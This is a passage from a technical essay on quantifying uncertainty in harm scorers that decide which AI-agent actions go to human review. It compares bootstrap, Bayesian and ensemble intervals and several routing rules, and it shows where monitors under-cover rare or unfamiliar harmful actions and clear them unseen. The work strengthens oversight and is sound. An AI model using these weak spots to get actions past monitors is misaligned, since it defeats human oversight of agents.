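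For classes A and B, the score is the observed harm rate, so refitting means counting the harmful cases in each resample. In class B, 35% of the resamples contain no harmful case and nearly 99% contain three or fewer. This gives an interval from 0 to 0.30, compared with a Wilson interval of 0.02 to 0.40. For class A, both methods give 0.07 to 0.13.

Drawing cases one at a time assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for actions from the same agent session. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studies the same problem with texts by the same author. If each group contains m cases and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, the variance of an estimated rate is larger by a factor of about

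1 + ρ(m − 1).

With 20 sessions of 50 actions each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 actions are then worth about 170 independent ones, and the interval should be 2.4 times as wide as one that treats the actions as independent. The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole sessions, or by resampling sessions and then actions within each. In Anglin's simulations, which grouped texts by author, the two-stage version was more accurate when each author had a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had only a few.

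### Heart-attack models from large and small samples

Riley and colleagues used data from a trial of heart-attack treatments to show how much sample size matters. They fitted a logistic regression with eight candidate predictors to all 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days, and fitted the same kind of model to a random sample of 500 patients, 35 of whom died. For each model, they ran 10,000 bootstrap refits and compared the resulting risk estimates for the same five patients.

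The small sample gave far wider intervals. One patient had an estimated risk of 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. Riley and colleagues conclude that the small model could not inform decisions for some patients, but whether a wide interval prevents a decision depends on the threshold. This patient's whole interval is above the cost model's treatment threshold of 0.02, which favors the more aggressive treatment. If an action had the same interval and the review threshold were 0.20, its risk could be on either side of the threshold.

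A bootstrap interval measures how much a score varies across refits, so it doesn't reveal an error that all the refits share. For example, a scorer that never receives the state of the repository will misjudge "git reset --hard" in every resample. Riley and colleagues therefore insist that the original model be well calibrated, because otherwise the bootstrap measures the uncertainty of predictions that are wrong on average.

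### Effective sample size

Effective sample size, p(1 − p)/Var(p), converts the same uncertainty into a number of cases. It originally required a formula for Var(p) that exists only for models such as logistic regression. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance of the bootstrap scores instead, which extends the measure to other types of model.

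For classes A and B, this gives 400 and 10, the actual numbers of labels. For the patient with a risk of 0.24, a rough calculation treats the interval as four standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.13 and the effective sample size is

0.24 × 0.76 / 0.13² ≈ 11.

The model learned from 500 patients, but its estimate for this patient is about as precise as a death rate observed among 11 similar people.

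Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to 23,034 American patients from the same trial. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but their effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (penalised logistic regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
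| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

Logistic regression is precise partly because it assumes a simple formula for risk, which lets it use dissimilar patients as evidence. If the formula is wrong, that precision is misleading. Its highest effective sample size exceeds the number of patients in the data, though such values occurred only at extremely low predicted risks. The random forest's median of 4 may also be partly due to its default settings, which Thomassen and colleagues kept to save computing time.

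These figures come from a parametric bootstrap, which keeps every patient's inputs but draws new outcomes from the fitted model. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.10 therefore dies in about 10% of the simulated datasets. In tests with a known answer, ordinary resampling greatly overstated the random forest's effective sample size and understated the neural network's. The overstatement would make the random forest's intervals too narrow. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate, but the tests favoured it because their data came from a model of the same type as the one being fitted. If a real scorer wrongly rates some kind of action as almost harmless, a parametric bootstrap will label nearly all of those actions harmless in the simulated data.

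### Resampling the calibration set

A faster procedure keeps the scorer fixed and resamples only the calibration set. In NEXUS, for example, this would mean drawing 60 plans with replacement from the 60 calibration plans and refitting the two numbers in the Platt curve, which takes a fraction of a second. The spread of the resulting curves shows how much a calibrated score of 0.74 depends on those 60 plans, but not how much it depends on the 240 plans used to fit the scorer.

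An interval made by resampling the calibration set depends only on the raw score, as does one from a calibration curve, so class B would get class A's narrow interval if the two shared a score. Resampling is therefore suitable for checking a threshold on the score, but not for finding unfamiliar actions among those with the same score.

### Asking a language-model judge again

When the scorer is a language model not trained on the overseer's labels, there may be nothing to refit. The spread of its repeated ratings of the same case measures how consistent the scorer is, but it is not a substitute for a bootstrap interval because the scorer can be consistently wrong.

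Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. Repeated scores from one model for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. But the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it. Averaging 100 calls would reduce the run-to-run error to about 4 points but leave the 219-point gap between models unchanged. Human labels were more useful, because adjusting each model's average to match 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160.

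Much of the run-to-run variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In Sunkavalli's tests, it accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0 would narrow such an interval slightly for some models and shrink it to a single point for one, which always gave the same score at that setting. It would hardly affect the judges' biases, since lowering the temperature changed no model's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

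Changing the judge's instructions reveals variation that repeated calls don't. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0. The judge rated responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. It rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of the model DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. Resampling the 400 requests would give an interval of roughly 10% to 17% around the lowest figure, far below the 37.5% from another prompt. Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt produced the most accurate ratings.

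*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares several of these sources of variation. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. Part of this variation may reflect the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between trials. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, and the two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the questions.

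The choice of scorer can also affect the estimate more than the choice of test cases. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares estimates of how often a model responds unsafely. Changing the scorer while keeping the prompts fixed gave a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the estimated rate, compared with 0.099 for changing the set of prompts. An overseer who resamples only the cases would miss the variation due to the scorer.

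### Modelling choices and changes of population

Refitting the scorer has a similar limitation, because every refit uses the same type of model, the same definitions and data from the same place. The ovarian-cancer experiment by Barreñada and colleagues shows how much this can leave out. For each size of training set, they built 59,400 models, which covered all 594 combinations of 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining the measurements and handling missing data, and three hospitals that supplied the training patients.

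The table shows the average width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates. It also shows the average share of models that differed from the majority on whether to operate, using a threshold of 0.10.

| Training cases | Width, sampling alone | Width, everything varied | Disagreement, sampling alone | Disagreement, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
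| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

A larger sample nearly eliminates sampling variation but barely reduces other sources of uncertainty. For a scorer with plenty of labels, a narrow bootstrap interval is therefore least trustworthy when the scorer moves to a new company or a new kind of agent.

The figure of 0.39 doesn't transfer directly to rare harms. In this dataset, 37% of the tumours were malignant, and Barreñada and colleagues note that rarer outcomes give narrower ranges. Their large training sets were also synthetic, generated from at most about 1,000 real patients per hospital. Some of the 59,400 models were poor. Even with 10,000 training cases, the worst had a strongly negative clinical utility, meaning that using it would be worse than having no model. Discarding such models would probably narrow the range, but varying the six predictors, which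 the experiment kept fixed, would have added more disagreement.

An overseer can include some of this variation by randomly choosing among several reasonable model types at each refit. Differences between populations are harder to include, because resampling one company's logs provides no information about how agents behave at another.

### No harms in 50 cases

The bootstrap fails completely when the labelled cases contain no harm. Suppose an overseer has labelled 50 actions of some type, all harmless. Every resample then consists of 50 harmless actions, so every estimated harm rate is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

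The exact upper limit is the harm rate r at which 50 harmless cases in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

The data are therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to about 5.8%, at the one-sided 95% level. The approximation 3/n, for n cases with no harm, gives 6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless cases, whereas the bootstrap gives an interval of 0 to 0 after a single harmless case.

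This matters most when harm is rare and severe. If the overseer weights a missed harm 100 times as heavily as a review, the threshold is 0.01. A rule that uses the exact limit sends these actions to review, but one that uses the bootstrap's upper end clears them all. If cleared actions produce no labels, the overseer may never discover the mistake.

With a true harm rate of 2%, 36% of samples of 50 contain no harm. The bootstrap interval for those samples is 0 to 0, so bootstrap intervals labelled 95% contain the true rate only about 64% of the time. Even with one harm in 50, the bootstrap interval is only 0 to 0.06, while the exact two-sided interval extends to 0.11.

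HarmBench has 25 requests for harassment, and in Zhang's results the judge rated none of the responses harmful under any of the 12 prompts. The reported difference between prompts is 0 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval of 0 to 0. By the exact calculation, the prompts could still disagree on up to 11% of such requests.

For a simple harm rate, the overseer can avoid the problem by using an exact or Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the bootstrap and found that, in small samples, its intervals contained the true value less often than stated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases.

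Some quantities have no such formula, including the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases that a scorer catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For these quantities, Anglin proposes adding one invented case of each kind before resampling. With 50 harmless actions, the overseer adds one harmful and one harmless action and draws samples of 52, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.058 for the proportion that are harmful. In Anglin's simulations, this version reached its stated coverage or more for proportions as high as 0.95, while the ordinary bootstrap often fell short. But the upper end in this example is above zero only because of the invented harmful action, so it reflects a convention about how cautious to be as well as the data.

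The same failure can remain hidden even when the scorer is refitted on each resample. If the training data contain no harmful example of some unusual action, the scorer cannot learn from any resample that the action is dangerous. Even if they contain one, about 37% of the resamples omit it.

### Ensembles in place of refitting

Refitting a logistic regression 1,000 times is quick, but training a large neural network even ten times may take too much compute. The refits also add computation when the scorer is in use, since each new action has to go through all of them. For small models, Thomassen and colleagues suggest running the bootstrap once during development, saving a minimal version of each refit and supplying these versions with the main model. They used 200 refits.

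For large networks, developers often train an ensemble instead, which is a small number of copies that start from different random settings and are each trained on all the data in a different random order. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) recommends this over resampling because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that resampling lowered the average accuracy of image classifiers. Training on a random 63% of the images without duplicates lowered it by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from the missing images.

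The spread of an ensemble's scores directly measures the effect of random choices in training, but it doesn't show how the scores would change with different labelled cases. Some researchers, though, treat an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian posterior.

How much this omission matters seems to depend on the amount of data. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) finds that the data contributed most of the variation when there were fewer than 5,000 training cases. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained networks 100 times on simulated patients. With 500 training cases and true risks between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of a patient's scores spanned 0.49 when the training data changed, and 0.14 when the data stayed fixed and the random start changed. The first range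 is more than three times the second, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite for classifiers of photographs, news articles and skin lesions, where random starts contributed more than resampling. An overseer with a few hundred labelled harms is probably closer to Miller and Blume's setting, so an ordinary ensemble would give intervals that are too narrow.

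One compromise is to give each copy in the ensemble its own random weights for the training cases, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* does in its main experiments. Every case then keeps some influence on every copy, and the spread of their scores reflects both the data and the random initialization. Five copies are still too few to give a meaningful 2.5th percentile, so the overseer has to estimate the interval from the standard deviation of the scores, which is also imprecise with so few.

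## Bayesian posterior intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution over the possible harm rates of a class of actions and updates it with the labels. Because of this starting distribution, the interval keeps some width even when the labelled cases contain no harm. For the 50 harmless actions that gave a bootstrap interval of 0 to 0, treating every harm rate as equally plausible at the start gives an upper limit of 5.7%, close to the exact limit of 5.8%. The drawback is that the starting distribution influences the result, most of all for classes with few labels.

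### The posterior for classes A and B

Statisticians call the starting distribution the prior. For a harm rate, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier harmful and harmless actions. A Beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 0.10 and the same weight as ten earlier actions, one of them harmful.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels at each possible harm rate r. For class B, with one harmful action in ten, it is

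10·r·(1 − r)⁹.

The likelihood of the ten labels is 0.39 at a rate of 0.10 and 0.12 at a rate of 0.30, a ratio of only about three to one for the lower rate. For the 400 labels of class A, the ratio is more than 10²⁰ to one.

The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. With a Beta prior, this means adding the counts of harmful and harmless cases to the prior's two parameters. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and h of n labeled cases are harmful, the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + n − h), and its mean is (a + h)/(a + b + n).

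| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40 of 400 | 1 of 10 |
| Posterior | Beta(41, 369) | Beta(2, 18) |
| Posterior mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.077 to 0.125 | 0.019 to 0.226 |
| Chance that the harm rate exceeds 0.20 | less than one in a million | 8% |

The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% credible interval. Given the prior and the labels, the harm rate has a 90% probability of being inside it. A confidence interval, such as Wilson's, doesn't support that statement about any single case, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read it that way.

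A point rule with a threshold of 0.20 clears both classes. An upper-bound rule that uses the 95th percentile reviews only class B.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to argue for posteriors in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a developer treats a score of 25% on some benchmark as a sign of a dangerous capability. Few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky, but a developer with only a point estimate has no other way to decide. A posterior gives the probability that the true score is above the threshold, though someone still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify acting. For class B, an overseer who only wants to minimise average loss would still clear the action, because the mean of 0.10 already includes the 8%.

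The same method works for graded severity. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each possible rating, and again computes the posterior mean and interval from a formula.

### How much the prior matters

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed harm rate. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, the prior's share of the weight is 10/410, or 2%, for class A and 10/20, or half, for class B. Other priors therefore change the results for class B much more:

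| Prior | A: mean | A: 95th percentile | B: mean | B: 95th percentile | B: chance of a rate above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.364 | 32% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.226 | 8% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.2% |

The last two priors have the same mean, but the third has the weight of 100 earlier actions instead of ten. Although the labels are the same in every row, the extra weight brings class B's upper bound below 0.20, so an upper-bound rule would clear it.

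The prior matters even more for a class with no labels. With Beta(1, 9), the 95th percentile is 0.28, so the rule sends the first actions to review, and the reviews stop after five harmless labels in a row. With a flat prior, they stop after 13. With Beta(10, 90), the rule clears the new class from the start, and a person may never see any of its actions.

A flat prior implies that half of all classes of action do harm more often than not, so it is less neutral than it looks. Luettgau and colleagues argue that such assumptions are often unreasonable. They recommend mildly informative priors, which rule out implausible values but are easy for data to overturn, and they suggest checking that data simulated from the prior look realistic. They answer the common complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that others can criticise a stated prior. This is a fair defence of priors in research.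 In routing, a flat prior mostly causes extra reviews, while an overconfident one lets harm through, so an overseer has a reason to prefer a prior that errs towards higher rates of harm.

A flat prior on graded ratings can have an unexpected effect. A flat Dirichlet prior over five severity ratings starts with a 40% probability of a 4 or 5. After ten ratings of 3 or lower, the estimated probability of a 4 or 5 is still 13%. A flat prior on the yes/no question "is this a 4 or 5?" would give 8% from the same labels.

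Some statisticians prefer to give no interval in such cases. The software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports nothing for fewer than 15 data points, so it would produce no analysis of class B. But a router still has to do something with the next class B action.

### Borrowing from similar classes

An overseer with many classes of action can estimate the prior from them. If their harm rates have mean m and variance v, the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has

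a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose the rates have a mean of 0.10. If their standard deviation is 0.09, a + b is about 10 and the prior is close to Beta(1, 9). If their standard deviation is only 0.03, a + b is 99 and the prior is close to Beta(10, 90). The other classes should therefore influence the estimate for class B more when their rates are more alike.

The observed rates vary more than the true ones because of chance in small samples. A hierarchical model allows for this by estimating the spread of the true rates together with the rates themselves. Luettgau and colleagues use a version in which each group's log-odds come from a shared normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The model pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the mean, strongly if the standard deviation is small and hardly at all if it is large, which is known as partial pooling.

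*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) measures how much a shared prior helps when each task has few trials. One quantity it estimates is the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task 60 times in a row, which resembles the chance that an agent runs 60 times without doing harm. The naive method raises each task's observed success rate to the 60th power, so five successes in five trials give an estimate of 100%. With a flat prior, the same five successes give 6/66, or 9%.

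Tironi and colleagues fitted one prior, a mixture of up to four Betas, to all the tasks in a benchmark. They compared estimates from five trials per task with reference values from 80. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 percentage points with the naive method to 1.4 with the shared prior. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8. The larger gain on the science questions is consistent with more tasks giving a better estimate of the prior, although Tironi and colleagues note that the models and the difficulty also differed. Their method estimates averages over a whole benchmark, so these results don't show how accurate it would be for a single sparse class.

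*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested two AI models as agents on 119 cybersecurity tasks from two benchmarks, normally with ten attempts per task. The testers varied the temperature, the prompt and the available tools, and fitted several statistical models to the results. A hierarchical beta-binomial model fitted best, with tasks grouped by benchmark and partial pooling between the two AI models. Adding another level to the hierarchy made the fit slightly worse.

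Raw success rates fell when the testers removed a tool, but the effect was not significant in the hierarchical model. In the same analysis, higher temperatures did reduce one AI model's success rate. Seah and colleagues measured success at hacking tasks, not harm, but an overseer who compares harm rates across types of action has data with the same nested structure.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of more reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

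Borrowing from other classes is dangerous when they differ from the class being estimated. Suppose reviewers label ten actions of a new type and find three harmful, while the established classes imply a Beta(10, 90) prior. The posterior mean is 13/110, or 0.12, and the 95th percentile is 0.17. Even a rule based on that upper bound would clear the class, although 30% of the labeled actions were harmful. Grouping unusual actions separately from routine ones would reduce this problem, but someone has to decide which actions belong together before the model can pool them.

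### Stated and actual coverage

A 95% credible interval contains the true harm rate 95% of the time if the true rates follow the prior and the rest of the model is correct. This 95% is an average over classes, and the coverage for a particular harm rate can be far from 95%.

With a Beta(1, 9) prior and ten labels, the 95th percentile of the posterior is 0.146 after no harmful labels, 0.226 after one and 0.296 after two. Used as an upper limit, it always exceeds a true rate of 0.10. It exceeds a true rate of 0.25 only when at least two of the ten labels are harmful, which happens 76% of the time. The limit can be too low only for classes with a rate above 0.146, so the underestimates are concentrated in the more dangerous classes. The effect on routing is smaller in this example, because one harmful label is enough to trigger review at a threshold of 0.20. A class with a rate of 0.25 would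 still go to review 94% of the time.

If dangerous classes are more common than the prior implies, average coverage falls too. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) argue in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that this is a serious weakness in practice, because many researchers choose a prior for convenience and not because they believe it. The prior matters less as data accumulate, but ten labels are too few for this to help. Bayesian intervals had good coverage in the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, but the test was favourable because they drew the true rates from the same flat prior that the intervals assumed.

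If the model of the data is wrong, a posterior interval has no guaranteed coverage, because the posterior accounts only for uncertainty about that model's parameters (*Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials*, 2025). *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) demonstrates this by leaving a relevant variable out of a simulated model. Ordinary 90% Bayesian intervals covered fewer than 90% of outcomes. Intervals adjusted to correct this reached 90% when the missing variable had a moderate effect, but fell short when the effect was three times as large.

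In a simulation, researchers can check coverage directly because they know the true risks. *Progression to the mean* (2026) does this for clinical models by counting the patients whose 95% credible interval contains their true risk. It finds acceptable coverage for all the methods it tests, though coverage for one is slightly below 95%.

An overseer doesn't know the true rates but can run an approximate version of the test on classes with many labels:

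1. Choose classes that played no part in setting the prior.
2. Compute each class's credible interval from ten randomly chosen labels.
3. Count how often the interval contains the harm rate among the class's remaining labels.

The test needs many remaining labels, because otherwise chance variation in them will look like a failure of the interval. It also needs many classes. With only 20, a method whose real coverage is 85% has an 18% chance of covering at least 19 of them and appearing to reach 95%.

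Coverage results can guide the choice of prior. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimates the share of spiral galaxies in a survey using 1,000 labelled galaxies and a prior built with an AI model. It suggests using the strongest prior that still gives the 90% intervals 90% coverage. When the true share is unknown, a bootstrap can estimate that coverage from the labelled sample.

### Correcting a posterior with calibration data

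Conformal calibration can correct the coverage of a Bayesian interval for something the overseer can observe, such as a severity rating. The Bayesian model predicts the distribution of the rating a reviewer would give, and the overseer takes the 95th percentile of that distribution as an initial upper bound. The overseer then corrects this bound on a calibration set, as CQR corrects a fitted quantile. The guarantee of average coverage then holds even if the prior is poor, although the model still determines which actions get wide intervals.

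For harm rates, the overseer must treat each class as a single case in the calibration set. A one-sided 95% bound then requires at least 19 well-labelled classes. With exactly 19, the correction is the largest amount by which any class's harm rate exceeds its bound. The new class must also be exchangeable with the old ones, which is doubtful if the overseer singled it out as unusual.

Liu and colleagues instead adjust the credible region so that it has the stated coverage at every possible value of the parameters. This protects against a wrong prior without any calibration classes, but it still assumes that the model of the data is right. After either correction, the interval can no longer be interpreted as containing the rate with 95% posterior probability.

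### Flagging cancer patients for review

In *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023) used posteriors to decide which predictions needed a person's attention. They used records of 8,439 patients, with 760 variables each, to predict who would need emergency or hospital care within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. Their best Bayesian model was a logistic regression with a prior that assumes most variables have almost no effect. It ranked patients as well as an ordinary penalised regression (both scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and also gave a distribution of risk for each patient.

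The model classified a patient automatically if the whole interval was on one side of a threshold, and otherwise flagged the patient as too uncertain. Riley and colleagues describe the threshold as 0.2, but the original paper used 0.16, the share of patients who needed such care. With an interval of one standard deviation on either side of the mean, the model flagged 28% of patients. With the 95% credible interval, it flagged 46%. The choice of interval therefore changed the number of reviews by almost two-thirds, with the same model and the same patients. (The paper calls the share of patients classified automatically "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.)

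Unlike an upper-bound rule, this rule doesn't flag a patient whose entire interval is above the threshold. In AI oversight, the equivalent would be to block an action automatically when its entire interval is above the threshold. An interval can cross the threshold because it is wide or because the risk is close to 0.16. When the risk is close to 0.16, a review to estimate it more precisely would gain little, since treating and not treating have almost the same expected loss. Fanconi and colleagues did not test whether clinicians made better decisions about the flagged patients.

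The posteriors were also wider for Black patients, with a typical uncertainty of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for white patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest this may be because only 233 patients in the data were Black. Other things being equal, an overlap rule would tend to send more people to review from a group with wider intervals.

### Approximate posteriors for neural scorers

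A Beta posterior follows from a formula, but most models need an approximation, and a poor one can do more damage than a debatable prior. Fanconi and colleagues compared two approximations for the same model and prior. Metropolis–Hastings sampling draws parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. Mean-field variational inference is usually faster because it fits a simpler distribution that treats the parameters as independent. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.03 with sampling and 0.24 with the variational method, which often put most of a patient's distribution near 0 or 1.

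A neural network has too many weights for ordinary sampling. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe several substitutes and test them for choosing which online comments to send to human moderators. In principle, each method draws several plausible sets of weights from the posterior, scores the case with each set and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty about the case's risk.

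Their deep ensemble treats ten separately trained copies of the language model BERT as ten draws from the posterior. Training and running the ensemble takes about ten times as much compute as a single model. Like bootstrap refits, the copies can all make the same mistake on an unfamiliar action. Suppose the copies' log-odds for a strange command range from −9 to −6. Despite this large disagreement, the corresponding risks are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so the upper end of the interval is still far below 0.20.

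Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and this method also does so during scoring. Kivlichan and colleagues scored each comment ten times, so running the model took about ten times as much computation, but training took no more than usual. The method's weakness is that the spread of the scores depends on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses. If the network gives the same weight to two warning signs, dropout removes each equally often, even if the network learned one from 400 examples and the other from ten. The interval can therefore be too narrow for the cases with the least evidence.

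A Gaussian-process output layer replaces the network's last layer with a model whose uncertainty grows with a case's distance from the training examples. The version that Kivlichan and colleagues tested, SNGP, also limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances between inputs. It needs one network and one pass per case, so it takes much less compute to run than an ensemble. If it gives an unfamiliar command a mean log-odds of −3 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95th percentile of the risk is 0.57, although the risk at the mean log-odds is only 0.05. But the layer measures distance in the network's own representation of the input, so the network may place a dangerous command close to a harmless one that looks similar and give both a narrow interval.

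An overseer can also lose the benefit of these methods by reducing their output to one number. Kivlichan and colleagues average the sampled risks to get p and use p(1 − p) as the uncertainty score. This is the total variance of a yes/no outcome, and it has two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[r(1 − r)] + Var(r),

where r is the uncertain risk. The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the total is 0.09 for both class A and class B. The epistemic part is 0.0002 for class A and 0.0043 for class B, about 20 times as large, but the total depends only on the mean. An overseer who wants to send class B to review and clear class A has to keep the variance, or an upper percentile, as a separate output.

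## How interval width changes which cases are reviewed

The routing rule determines whether a wide interval sends a case to a reviewer. More uncertainty leads to more reviews under some rules, but under others it delays an automatic block or only changes the order in which reviewers see the cases.

### The routing rules

Let s be the point estimate of an action's risk, and let L and U be the lower and upper ends of its interval. The review threshold τ is still 0.20.

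The point rule sends an action to review when s ≥ τ, regardless of the interval. Testing laboratories also ignore uncertainty when they pass any product whose measured value is within the limit, a rule they call simple acceptance or "shared risk". ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, states in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that when the measured value is exactly on the limit, there is up to a 50% chance that the true value is outside it.

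The upper-bound rule reviews an action when U ≥ τ. Laboratories get the same effect by moving the limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British accreditation service UKAS, gives the example of a maximum storage temperature of 4.0 °C, where a reading passes only if it is at most 4.0 °C minus the 95% measurement uncertainty. This margin, called a guard band, limits the risk of a wrong pass to 2.5%.

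*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) applies an upper-bound rule to AI agents that manage wireless networks. The method groups past decisions by action type and calibrated score, then computes an exact upper confidence limit for the unsafe rate in each group. The system bases its decisions on this limit, never on the score alone. Within each action type, the method also raises any group's limit to match the highest limit among lower-scoring groups if it would otherwise be smaller. For example, if three successive score groups have limits of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.09, the last becomes 0.15. A shortage of labels in one score group can therefore make the system more cautious at every higher score.

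A lower-bound rule suits automatic blocking, where the overseer wants strong evidence before stopping useful work. It blocks an action when the lower bound L reaches a threshold, say 0.80. According to ILAC, anti-doping laboratories similarly set their decision limit at the permitted limit plus 1.645 standard uncertainties, and police need a margin above the speed limit before they issue a ticket.

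Under the overlap rule, the system sends an action to human review when its interval contains the threshold τ and decides automatically when the whole interval is on one side of τ. Fanconi and colleagues used this rule for chemotherapy patients.

A width rule sends an action to review when U − L exceeds a maximum, whatever the risk. The *Decision Policies Guide* for the Calibrated Explanations software library recommends this rule to users who need bounded uncertainty at every predicted value. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* also suggests that a narrow interval reduces the need for manual review. That is reasonable for essay grades, since a reliable grade needs no checking, but it doesn't work for harm. An action with a risk between 0.86 and 0.93 would skip review because its interval is narrow, even though it is very likely to be harmful.

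Laboratories can instead require the interval to be narrow enough before they decide on a pass or fail. In one UKAS example, a pressure of up to 120 kPa passes and one above 130 kPa fails, but only if the uncertainty is at most 2 kPa. In all other cases the laboratory repeats the test.

A three-way rule clears, blocks or escalates each case. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies two thresholds to a point score. Director AI's *Conformal & Uncertainty-Aware Routing*, the documentation of a tool that checks AI answers for made-up content, describes a version that uses the interval. By default, the tool allows an answer if the interval's upper bound (U) is at most 0.2 and rejects it if the lower bound (L) is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it sends the answer to a human if the interval is at least 0.5 wide or there are fewer than 30 calibration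 cases, and to a stronger AI model if neither is true.

The table applies the rules to five actions, each with its score and interval. The width rule uses a maximum width of 0.30, and the three-way rule uses Director AI's defaults, assuming enough calibration data.

| Rule | Class A: 0.10 (0.07–0.13) | Class B: 0.10 (0.02–0.40) | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) | 0.85 (0.45–0.97) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
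| Point | clear | clear | review | review | review |
| Upper-bound | clear | review | review | review | review |
| Lower-bound | no block | no block | no block | no block | block |
| Overlap | clear | review | block | block | block |
| Width alone | clear | review | clear | review | clear |
| Three-way | clear | stronger model | stronger model | review | block |

With a threshold of 0.20, the overlap rule blocks an action that is as likely to be harmless as harmful. To avoid this, an overseer needs a separate, higher threshold for blocking, as in the three-way rule.

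Under the three-way rule, class B goes to a stronger model because its interval is less than 0.5 wide. This helps if the stronger model is more accurate on the command than the scorer, but it may have been trained on just as few examples. Director AI describes the interval as conformal, with guaranteed coverage of the probability of hallucination. But Barber's theorem rules out narrow intervals with such a guarantee for a probability, so an operator should find out what the intervals actually cover before relying on the cut-offs.

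### The effective threshold

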